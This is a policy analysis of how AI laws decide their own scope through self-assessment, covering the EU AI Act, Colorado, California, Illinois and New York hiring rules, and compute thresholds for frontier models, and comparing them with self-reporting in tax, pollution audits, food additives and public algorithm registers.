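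Twenty-one of those 67 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Among the 11 people the researchers watched, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. The researchers saw several people misread a term and so reach the wrong class. They warn that people who are unsure may carry on with an answer that could be wrong. In the section on prohibited uses, several participants considered how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use.

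These errors appear to have been honest, and some made a system look riskier than it was. The participants had little reason to shade their answers. They also had definitions, worked examples and an expert's contact details, though only six of the 67 clicked on those details. A small firm with a copy of the Act and no lawyer would probably do worse. But Schnitzer and colleagues do not give an error rate, and the participants brought their own projects, so the study does not show how often two coworkers would classify the same system differently.

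### Which clauses caused the doubt

The white paper for the 2023 study groups its unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and EU product safety law, according to appliedAI's contents list. Schnitzer and colleagues found that product safety caused the most trouble. A system is high-risk by this route if it is a product, or a "safety component" of one, that needs an outside assessment under any of 20 other EU laws. Nine participants had difficulty determining whether this applied, which requires an engineer to know what each of those laws covers and when it requires an assessor. The AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation also define "safety component" differently, so someone who knows machinery law well can misclassify a system without realizing it.

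The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help more with the listed uses. Their broad interpretation of the employment uses would settle most arguments about ranking software. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft also excludes systems meant only for cybersecurity and tools that lawyers use for their clients, since those lawyers are not acting for a court.

The draft has a separate part on product law, but a provider still has to read the law for its own product. That law can also change. The European Union amended the machinery regulation in the same act that postponed the high-risk duties, so earlier answers about robots may already be out of date.

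Guidelines also cannot settle doubts about facts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers but can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. Even a vendor that understands the rule must decide which purpose it intends if it sells to both kinds of customer. Inspectors might change several classifications in these cases by asking for the customer list, whereas a better definition would change few.

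### What the EU database will show

The EU database will hold the listed systems that providers register as high-risk and those they declare exempt. The European Commission's *Article 71* says most of the information will be public. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* says the database's launch has apparently been delayed to the second half of 2027. It adds that the EU did not postpone the separate article on registration, which could mean that firms have had to register since August 2026. This argument is weak because the rules that make a listed system high-risk do not apply yet.

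Even when the database is running, it will leave out many systems. It covers only the listed uses, so a medical device that is high-risk as a product will not appear. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* sets out. The database will also omit any system whose provider decided that its use was not listed.

Researchers will not be able to test the Commission's forecast with the database, because the database does not count systems that are not high-risk. If it contains 3,000 high-risk systems, they could be 5 per cent of 60,000 systems or 25 per cent of 12,000.

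The database will not give a coverage rate either. Suppose it lists 300 recruitment tools as high-risk and 100 as exempt. If all the exemptions are sound and no vendor has wrongly failed to register, the coverage rate is 100 per cent. If another 200 vendors have wrongly decided that their tools have no listed use, the rate is 60 per cent, but the database entries are the same.

It could still be the first public record of how different firms classify similar products. If one vendor registers a ranking program as high-risk and a competitor declares a near-identical one exempt, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the vendor that paid for compliance has a reason to complain. From December 2027, according to Uuk, some deployers must send the authority the results of a fundamental rights assessment for each high-risk system they use. The authority could then check whether the vendor had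 registered the system. But most deployers will accept the vendor's classification, so this check will catch few misclassified systems.

Researchers could also check which products in a trade directory of recruitment software have no entry in the EU database. A missing entry would not prove a violation, but it would be a stronger reason to investigate than a missing audit report is in New York, because vendors advertise what their products are for.

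## Do other AI laws use triggers that are harder to avoid?

Whether New York's hiring law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's score, which only the employer knows. Some other American states also consider the software's part in a decision, but they cover software that plays a smaller part or require the employer to prove that the law doesn't apply. Laws on the most powerful AI models use a numerical threshold, and the EU's laws on large online platforms let the European Commission name the firms they cover.

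| Law | Who decides first | On what fact | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, automated decisions | The employer, lender or other user | Whether the output was more than a minor factor | The attorney general, using the firm's records |
| California, privacy rules | The business | Whether a person was really involved | The state's privacy agency, using the firm's records |
| Illinois, AI in employment | The employer | Whether it uses AI in hiring and similar decisions | The vendor, and sometimes applicants |
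| EU AI Act, largest models | The developer | Operations used in training | The Commission, if it gets the training records |
| California and New York, largest models | The developer | Operations used in training, and revenue | Anyone, for revenue in published accounts; hardly anyone, for operations |
| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission | Monthly users in the EU | Rivals and firms that measure web traffic, roughly |
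| EU Digital Markets Act | The Commission | Turnover or market value, and users | Investors and rivals |

### Colorado's two tests

Colorado replaced its first applicability test before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that made, or were "a substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The act defined that phrase more broadly than it sounds, to include any AI output that helped with a decision and could have altered it. An AI ranking that counted for 5 per cent of a decision would have qualified, because it could change the result in a close case.

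The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April and that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature left several requirements out of the new act, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

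The remaining duties are mostly to inform people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer that uses a covered tool to post a notice. If the employer turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. A tool is covered if its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and affects the outcome.

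In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the stricter one, a factor was de minimis only if it was trifling or incidental, regardless of how much more the other factors mattered. Under the looser one, a factor was de minimis if it was not "a substantial factor", which might be the case if independent information played a significantly larger role. A ranking that counted for a fifth of the decision would be covered under the first reading but might not be under the second. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the second reading would make it easier for a firm to claim that its tool fell outside the act.

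The department chose the second for its October draft, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The draft rules thus restored "substantial factor", which the legislature had removed from the test, with a meaning closer to its ordinary sense than before.

### Making the employer prove it

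Under both readings, the department would presume material influence, and therefore coverage, if the software produced a score or rank about a person, the decision-maker saw that result or saw only what it let through, and the decision agreed with it. The employer could rebut this presumption with evidence. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips thought the description fitted most résumé-ranking software.

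Crenshaw objected that the last condition treated correlation as causation, since a trained recruiter who agrees with the software for her own reasons would still trigger the presumption. That is true, but a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and this recruiter has evidence to rebut it. The burden of keeping records is a stronger objection, because Colorado has no size threshold and a firm with ten employees would also have to keep notes.

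The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to the recruiters' newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). As Staney quotes them, the presumption now applies once the employer has reviewed the score before or during the decision, and a decision that departs from the score now counts as evidence for rebutting it. The Chamber seems to have got rid of the condition it disliked but ended up with a wider presumption.

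The rules include a hiring example in which a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. That evidence has to show that the manager had enough time, information, expertise and authority to reach an independent view. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

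Colorado's presumption requires the employer to show that the ranking mattered little, much as Uber had to show the Amsterdam court what its reviewers did. In New York, the city would have to show that the ranking outweighed every other criterion. The presumption raises s, the chance in the earlier calculation that a checker finds the tool in scope.

It still has no effect until somebody checks, so the employer decides first, in private, whether its tool is covered. The act requires a "deployer" to keep records for three years, but it defines a deployer as someone who uses a covered tool. An employer that thinks its tool is not covered therefore has no duty to keep records, although throwing away the interview notes would be unwise.

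The penalty is also weak for now. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing. An employer that wrongly decides the act doesn't apply to it and gets caught can post its notice, start explaining its decisions and pay nothing. F is then zero, so a higher s makes no difference. Firms that break the law knowingly or repeatedly lose this protection, but it is hard to say that an employer with a plausible argument about its reviewers broke the law knowingly.

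There will also be few checks. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a post. If that covers 100 working days and each investigation takes five, it pays for 20 investigations in the whole state. Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act. Staney reports that a court order in that case has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The act still takes effect on 1 January 2027.

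A large employer that wants to comply may, like the lender under Article 22, still find it cheaper to accept that the law covers it and review only the cases of people who ask than to review and document every file. But every rejected applicant then learns that software scored them, and some may talk to a lawyer.

### California's narrower test

California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

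This test is close to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, and California reached it by narrowing an earlier draft. The privacy agency's draft of November 2024 also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer used as a key factor. The bank's ranking, at 40 per cent, would have met that test. Business groups and the governor, Gavin Newsom, objected, and the agency dropped the phrase in May 2025. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, has since cited the California test as a model for Colorado, whose threshold it calls "significantly lower".

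The rule specifies what a business's reviewers have to do, but an applicant cannot see whether they do it. The British employers that the ICO questioned would also have trouble under this rule, because a manager who glances at the lowest scorers before rejecting them has not analysed anything.

Outsiders can often check one of California's scope conditions, the size of the business. The rules bind only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small employer can use software to reject every applicant and have no obligations under these rules. Colorado's law covers employers of any size, including non-profit organisations.

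A covered employer in California must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person. It need not do so if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception is also the first to decide whether it applies.

### Illinois and the one-ranking test

Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when an employer uses AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions, regardless of how much weight the AI's output carries. The employer must tell people that it uses AI for these decisions, and must not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. The law would still apply to the bank if it rewrote its policy so that the ranking counted for a third instead of 40 per cent.

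The employer still has to decide whether its software is AI. Illinois defines AI much as the EU does, by whether a system infers how to produce its output, so a program that adds up points set by hand would probably not qualify. A personnel department may also not know that a recruiter has been pasting CVs into a chatbot. But other people can find out these facts. Vendors advertise that their products use AI, and an applicant who has seen such an advertisement but received no notice can cite that in a complaint to the state's Department of Human Rights. Illinois also lets people take discrimination claims to court, while Colorado's act gives them no new right to sue.

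The table applies the four rules to one résumé-ranking program. It assumes that the program uses machine learning and that each employer hires in all four places and is large enough for California's rules to apply.

| How the employer uses the ranking | New York | Colorado | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain interviews the top twenty and reads no files | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
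| Bank gives it 40 per cent, and recruiters study every file | Covered | Covered unless the bank proves otherwise | Not covered | Covered |
| Retailer gives it a third, and recruiters study every file | Not covered, unless it overrules | Covered unless the retailer proves otherwise | Not covered | Covered |
| Retailer's recruiters see only the top 200 of 2,000 | Covered | Covered | Covered for the other 1,800 | Covered |

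Colorado's result for the retailer is the least certain. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included a model explanation from an employer that weighted an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores, so the department evidently thought such a score could count. Under the looser reading it later adopted, a retailer with good records might show that the other two-thirds played a significantly larger role. The bank, with a split of 60 per cent to 40, would find that harder to show.

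Because the Illinois law covers so many tools, its notice doesn't tell an applicant much. The notice may refer to a program that ranks applicants or to one that only tidies up their CVs. If Illinois also required a bias audit like New York's for every such tool, employers would have a strong reason to argue about what AI means, and legislators would probably have written a narrower law. Colorado reduced the duties in its act when it rewrote it, and California narrowed the scope of its rules. Lawmakers seem to get a wide trigger only if they attach a light duty to it, though four rules are too few to prove a pattern.

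### Counting operations

A numerical threshold avoids arguments about what "substantially" means. If a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, or is certain to, the EU AI Act requires its developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. It must publish a list of all the models it classifies this way.

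The developer does the counting. One common estimate for the main training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer must notify. An outsider who can only guess that the developer used between 10 and 30 trillion tokens gets a range from 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 and cannot tell which side the model is on.

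Even the developer's figure is an estimate, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept it if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 could therefore have taken 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and a developer may have spread that computing over many projects.

Operations can also be counted from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 10^25 operations if they run for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed. A company that rents out the chips could therefore make a rough check, though it could not easily tell training from other work. The check would also miss developers that use their own data centres.

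California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that crosses it counts as a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a test based on how much a developer spent on computing, then amended it to follow California's figures. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

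Revenue is easier to check than computing use, because auditors and tax authorities already examine it, but it is a worse indicator of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing on sale yet does not count as large under either act, regardless of what models it has trained.

### Capable models below the line

A clear threshold can be hard to check and can still fail to cover the models it is meant for. For example, a developer might train most of its models, including some of the most capable on the market, with fewer than 10^26 operations, while outsiders estimate that they took more.

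Under SB 53 those models are not frontier models, so the duties that apply to each new frontier model do not cover them. Their developer is still a frontier developer if any of its other models has crossed the compute threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same models may well exceed it.

An official who relied on the outside estimates would misclassify these models and demand reports that the developer does not owe. In other cases, an estimate could lead an official to miss reports that are owed. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm any figures that the developer published. A developer's own staff are best placed to contradict its count, and SB 53 protects some employees who report violations.

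The larger problem is that legislators chose the computing threshold as a stand-in for what a model can do, and better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. In 2027, a developer could then match a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 by using about 1.1 × 10^25. The developer would not have to hide anything or change its plans to stay out of scope.

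Lawmakers can change the thresholds. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. But a lower threshold would also cover old, weak models that took a lot of computing to train, and their developers would complain with some justification. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, which handles this problem better if the Commission knows enough about the model.

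### Platforms with 45 million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service. The Act required platforms to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April. The list has since grown to more than twenty.

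The platforms still count their own users, but the Commission doesn't have to accept the result. Pornhub's owner published a figure of 33 million, and the Commission designated the site anyway in December 2023. Advertisers and measurement firms also collect data on web traffic, so officials can check a company's figure against theirs. No similar data exists on how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

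Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its designation in court. It had reported more than 83 million users, but argued that only about 30 million counted because the rest had looked at goods sold by Zalando itself, not by outside sellers on its platform. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it. Zalando could not show which users had seen the outside sellers' goods, so the Commission could count them all. Amazon lost a separate challenge two months later.

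### Gatekeepers and their rebuttals

Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest platforms, the Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers". It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service, such as an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting these thresholds, and the Commission then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate it. In September 2023, four months after the Act began to apply, the Commission designated six gatekeepers and listed 22 of their services, and Booking became the seventh gatekeeper in May 2024.

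ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that its market value came mainly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms such as Meta's. The Commission rejected these arguments. The General Court refused to suspend the designation, so ByteDance had to comply from March 2024 while the case was still running, and in July the court upheld the Commission's decision. A firm that assesses itself, by contrast, benefits from delay because its own conclusion stands in the meantime.

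Apple had more success with its messaging service, iMessage, which also met the thresholds. Apple argued that iMessage was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and the Commission agreed in February 2024 after a five-month investigation. The Commission accepted the same argument from Microsoft for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service.

Some of Apple's other arguments resemble ones an employer might make in New York. Apple claimed that its App Store was five stores, one for each type of device, and that only the iPhone's was big enough to meet the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one store. In April 2024, the Commission also designated the iPad's operating system, although it had not met the thresholds.

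iMessage left the rule's scope, as the retailer's ranking program does in New York, and the decision may even have been generous. But Apple had to put its case to an authority first, and its rivals knew about the case and could comment on it.

### Why a list suits a few large firms

The Commission could name the gatekeepers in four months because there were only a handful of candidates, all well known. It relied mainly on one set of figures for each company or service, and those figures change slowly. The firms had the lawyers to contest a bad decision, so the Commission had reason to decide each case carefully.

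Hiring software differs in all these respects. Suppose 10,000 employers in a city might use it, and an official needs five working days to find out how one employer weighs the software's scores. One official could assess 44 employers in a 220-day working year, so the city would need about 227 officials to assess them all within a year. By then, many employers would have changed their software or procedures, and the retailer can move in or out of the scope of New York's law by editing a spreadsheet.

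Size is also a better guide to harm for platforms than for employers. A social network with 1,000 users can do little damage to public debate, so the Commission can leave it off the list with little risk. But an applicant rejected by biased software loses the job whether the employer has 50 staff or 50,000. An authority that named only the largest employers would cover many applicants quickly, but the rule would not protect anyone who applied elsewhere.

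Developers of the most powerful AI models are more like the gatekeepers, because there are few enough of them that an authority could write to every one. But the authority has no fact about them as visible as a platform's user numbers, because it has to get both the operation count and most of what it knows about a model's abilities from the developer.

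## What has raised coverage in other fields that rely on self-assessment?

Tax offices, pollution boards and food regulators also rely on the people they regulate to report many of the facts. Some have checked self-assessments in ways that AI regulators have not tried, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Tax: a second source for the same fact

A taxpayer decides what income to declare, much as an employer in New York decides whether its software counts as an AEDT. But the Danish tax office doesn't have to rely on taxpayers to declare most of their income, because employers report wages and banks report interest.

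In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by a third party, but a lot on income reported only by the taxpayer, such as earnings from self-employment. People who had been audited or had received a letter declared more self-reported income the next year. Neither audits nor letters made any difference to income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. Auditors can only find evasion that leaves a trace, so the true gap in evasion between the two kinds of income was probably wider.

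The closest AI equivalent would be for vendors of hiring software to send DCWP a yearly list of their customers in New York. DCWP could then use these lists, as well as complaints and published audits, to look for covered employers. The lists would also allow a better estimate of the share of covered employers that have posted an audit report. In the Cornell figures, 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city had posted one, so the share among covered employers was at least 5 per cent. If complete vendor lists showed that only 120 of the 267 had bought ranking software, at most 120 could be covered, and the share would be at least 12 per cent.

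DCWP would still learn less from a customer list than the tax office learns from a wage report. The wage report gives the taxable amount, but the vendor's list shows only that an employer has the software, and whether New York's law applies depends on how heavily the employer relies on it. The list would be more useful in Illinois, where the law applies to any employer that uses AI in hiring.

Vendors also have weaker reasons to report honestly than employers do when reporting wages. An employer can usually deduct wages from its taxable profit, so it gains little by under-reporting them. A vendor might win business by keeping its customers off the list, so the city would need to penalise omissions and compare the list with the customers named in the vendor's advertising. Vendor reports would also miss employers that built their own ranking programs and recruiters who paste CVs into a chatbot.

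### Pollution: auditors whom the plant does not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must send the state's pollution board a yearly audit. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, as an employer does under Local Law 144. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants.

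Audits were unreliable at the plants that kept the existing system. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants they measured met the legal limit. When independent engineers rechecked the same plants towards the end of the second year, 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above the limit. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, and many auditors seem not to have taken full measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

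The other plants, about half of the 473 and chosen at random, moved to a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

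Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The experiment introduced all four features together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

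The new system did not clearly increase the share of plants that filed an audit. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants in the new system filed, against 74 per cent in the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. In terms of the earlier calculation, plants in the new system had a lower C, because they no longer paid the auditor, but a higher L, because the auditor was more likely to report a violation. These two changes may have offset each other.

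Some of the missing plants had closed or changed their products. But Duflo and colleagues note that plants that do not file usually claim the rule does not cover them, even though the official penalty for a covered plant that does not file is closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Whether a plant is covered depends on what it makes, how much waste water it produces and where the water goes. The pollution board had no definitive list of covered plants. The researchers picked 633 plants from the available data, then dropped 160, a quarter, when more detailed information showed they were not covered.

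New York could adopt much of this system. If the city assigned auditors and paid them from a fund, employers could not choose a lenient one, and the city could check whether 98 per cent of impact ratios are in fact above the four-fifths line. But an employer that believes it is not covered by the law would never ask for an auditor. The Gujarat experiment did not include random visits to plants that had not filed, though such visits might have caught plants that wrongly claimed the rules did not cover them.

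### Food ingredients: deciding without telling anyone

Since 1958, American firms have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding a new substance to food, unless it is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) for that use. A firm can decide for itself that a substance is GRAS, and it does not have to tell FDA. GRAS status requires publicly available safety data and general agreement among qualified experts, which is hard to reconcile with a decision that nobody outside the firm has seen.

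Consumer Reports' food policy staff estimate that there are roughly 1,000 undisclosed GRAS substances (Ronholm and Hansen, *A Regulatory Mirage*, 2026). The Environmental Defense Fund, another campaign group, argues in *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber FDA reviews* (2024) that firms may have made more undisclosed decisions than FDA has reviewed. Both are estimates, since firms are free to keep these decisions secret, and they do not show how many of the decisions were wrong. A firm may have left a safe flavouring undisclosed because filing a notice costs money.

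Even firms that notify FDA can avoid its conclusion by withdrawing the notice. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, they withdraw about 17 per cent of notices. Some then fix the problem and resubmit, but others keep selling the substance as GRAS without further review.

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told FDA to look into ending this route. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a proposed rule published on 11 August, would make notices compulsory. Notification is still voluntary because the rule is not final, and the public can comment until 9 December 2026. The rule would take effect 60 days after FDA publishes the final version, and firms would have another 18 months to comply, according to the law firm Manatt (*FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*, 2026).

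Firms would still make the first decision and could start selling a substance before they notified FDA. The proposal has seven exceptions, including one for uses that FDA has already reviewed without raising questions (Gibson Dunn, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*, 2026). For substances already on the market, firms would have a year to submit a short form without safety data. In its impact analysis, FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5 million a year, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million, and puts no monetary value on the benefits.

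The penalty for failing to notify would be light. Food containing the substance could stay on sale, and FDA would only take the missing notice into account when choosing which substances to review. Ronholm and Hansen conclude that disclosure of existing substances would remain "essentially voluntary". They are probably right about firms that have something to hide, since FDA cannot prioritize a substance it does not know about. The rule could still lead many other firms to notify, and food manufacturers might start refusing ingredients without a notice.

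FDA may also lack the legal authority and the staff to run the scheme. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory expects a court challenge, because FDA said in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices (*Self-GRAS No More?*, 2026). Another firm, Beveridge & Diamond, notes that FDA had long thought mandatory notices would take too many of its resources (*No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, 2026).

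Under FDA's proposal, food ingredient firms would make their own decision first and then put it on record, roughly as AI providers will under the EU's AI Act when the Article 6(3) exemption starts to apply. The AI Act has heavier penalties, but only providers that accept they have a listed use must register. FDA's notice requirement would be broader, covering any firm that relies on GRAS status unless an exception applied.

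### Employment status: a presumption that workers can invoke

A firm that hires a driver or a designer usually makes the first decision on whether that person is an employee or an independent contractor. Contractors are often cheaper, because they have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Several American states use an "ABC test", which presumes that a worker is an employee unless the firm proves that the worker:

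- is free from the firm's control,
- does work outside its usual business, and
- runs an independent trade.

California applied the test widely through AB5, a law that took effect in January 2020. The state eventually exempted more than 100 occupations, according to *California misclassification law hurt employment*, published by SHRM, an association of personnel managers. Uber and Lyft also paid for a campaign to exempt drivers who work through apps, and voters approved the exemption in November 2020. California, like Colorado with its AI act, narrowed a broad law after businesses objected.

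Researchers disagree about the results. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, says the ABC test has reduced misclassification in the states that use it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, compared occupations in California with the same occupations in other states before and after AB5. It found that self-employment in the affected occupations fell by 10.5 per cent on average and total employment by 4.4 per cent, with no clear growth in traditional jobs.

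If AB5 had only turned contractors into employees, self-employment would have fallen and total employment would have stayed the same. In the Mercatus figures, self-employment fell by 10.5 per cent and total employment by 4.4 per cent, so many contractors seem to have lost work instead. But their losses probably don't explain the whole fall in total employment. They would do so only if about 42 per cent of workers had been self-employed, and in most occupations the share is much smaller. Employees must then have lost jobs too, which a rule about contractors does not readily explain. This is a rough check, because the two averages may weight occupations differently, but it suggests that something else also reduced employment in California in 2020, perhaps the pandemic, which began two months after AB5 took effect.

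In a later Mercatus study of several states with ABC tests, Palagashvili (2024) reports that the test reduced self-employment by 4 to 9 per cent within two years. The estimated long-run fall was 3.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from no effect. She was still investigating whether later exemptions and court rulings had weakened the test.

Neither Mercatus result measures coverage, because self-employment can fall for two reasons. Some firms may have stopped misclassifying employees, which raises the coverage rate. Others may have stopped hiring genuine freelancers for fear of losing a dispute over their status, which is over-compliance. The Economic Policy Institute stresses the first reason and Mercatus the second, but the employment figures don't show how much each contributed.

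A presumption works better for employment than it would for hiring software because workers can invoke it. A driver knows who sets her hours and can claim unpaid wages if the firm has misclassified her. A job applicant in Colorado benefits from a similar presumption but can't see whether a recruiter looked at her score. The Digital Markets Act's presumption avoids this problem because it depends on figures the Commission can check.

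### Public registers: governments that assess themselves

Government departments also decide for themselves whether transparency rules cover their software. They have no profits to protect, so they are a test of how well self-assessment works when there is little financial motive to opt out.

The UK introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Public bodies could use it to publish a record of what each algorithmic tool did and how. While the standard was voluntary, they published only a handful of records. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use it. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) explains that departments had to list every tool that interacted directly with the public or significantly influenced decisions affecting the public,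 and then publish a record for each.

The announcement alone did not produce many records. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the work, recalled that ministers' agreement did not get their teams to file records, so her unit had to persuade the teams (Open Government Partnership, *United Kingdom digital governance story*). On 17 December 2024, the government published a detailed policy on which tools were in scope. Departments then published almost 30 records in about two months, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). The government also made compliance part of the rules for approving departments' technology spending, which gave officials outside each department a reason to ask about its tools.

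By April 2026 there were 125 records, and the government had met its target of publishing one for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025 (*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*). The departments identified these tools themselves, so the government could meet its target even if they missed some. Coverage for that group was 100 per cent if departments found every tool, but 50 per cent if they missed as many as they found.

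New York City has the same difficulty with its own agencies, which report their algorithmic tools each year under a separate law, Local Law 35. The city says its March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies were reporting more fully or just that they were using more software. In a follow-up to its 2023 audit of the city's AI governance, the State Comptroller's office found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The city also assessed the tools' risks only on a "consultative or voluntary basis".

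The city was due to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. Route Fifty reports that by late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

These registers suggest that removing the financial motive is not enough to produce full coverage. Somebody in each department has to know what software it uses, recognise that a tool is in scope and find time to write the record. Private firms face the same problems and have more to lose from disclosure. A government can pressure its own departments by withholding technology funding, but it cannot do this to most private employers.

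### Experiments and before-and-after comparisons

These cases differ in how well they rule out other explanations. In an experiment, the new rule is assigned at random, so the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

| Measure | What the evidence compares | What else could explain the difference |
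|---|---|---|
| Audits and warning letters in Denmark | Taxpayers chosen at random and the rest | Little apart from chance |
| Third-party reporting in Denmark | Two kinds of income, checked by random audits | Differences between the people who earn each kind |
| New audit system in Gujarat | Plants chosen at random and the rest | Little apart from chance |
| ABC test in California | Occupations there and in other states, before and after 2020 | The pandemic and other changes in California |
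| Compulsory records in the UK | Numbers of records before and after | Growing use of AI, and officials' efforts to persuade departments |

FDA's rule is missing from the table because it has not taken effect and has no results to compare.

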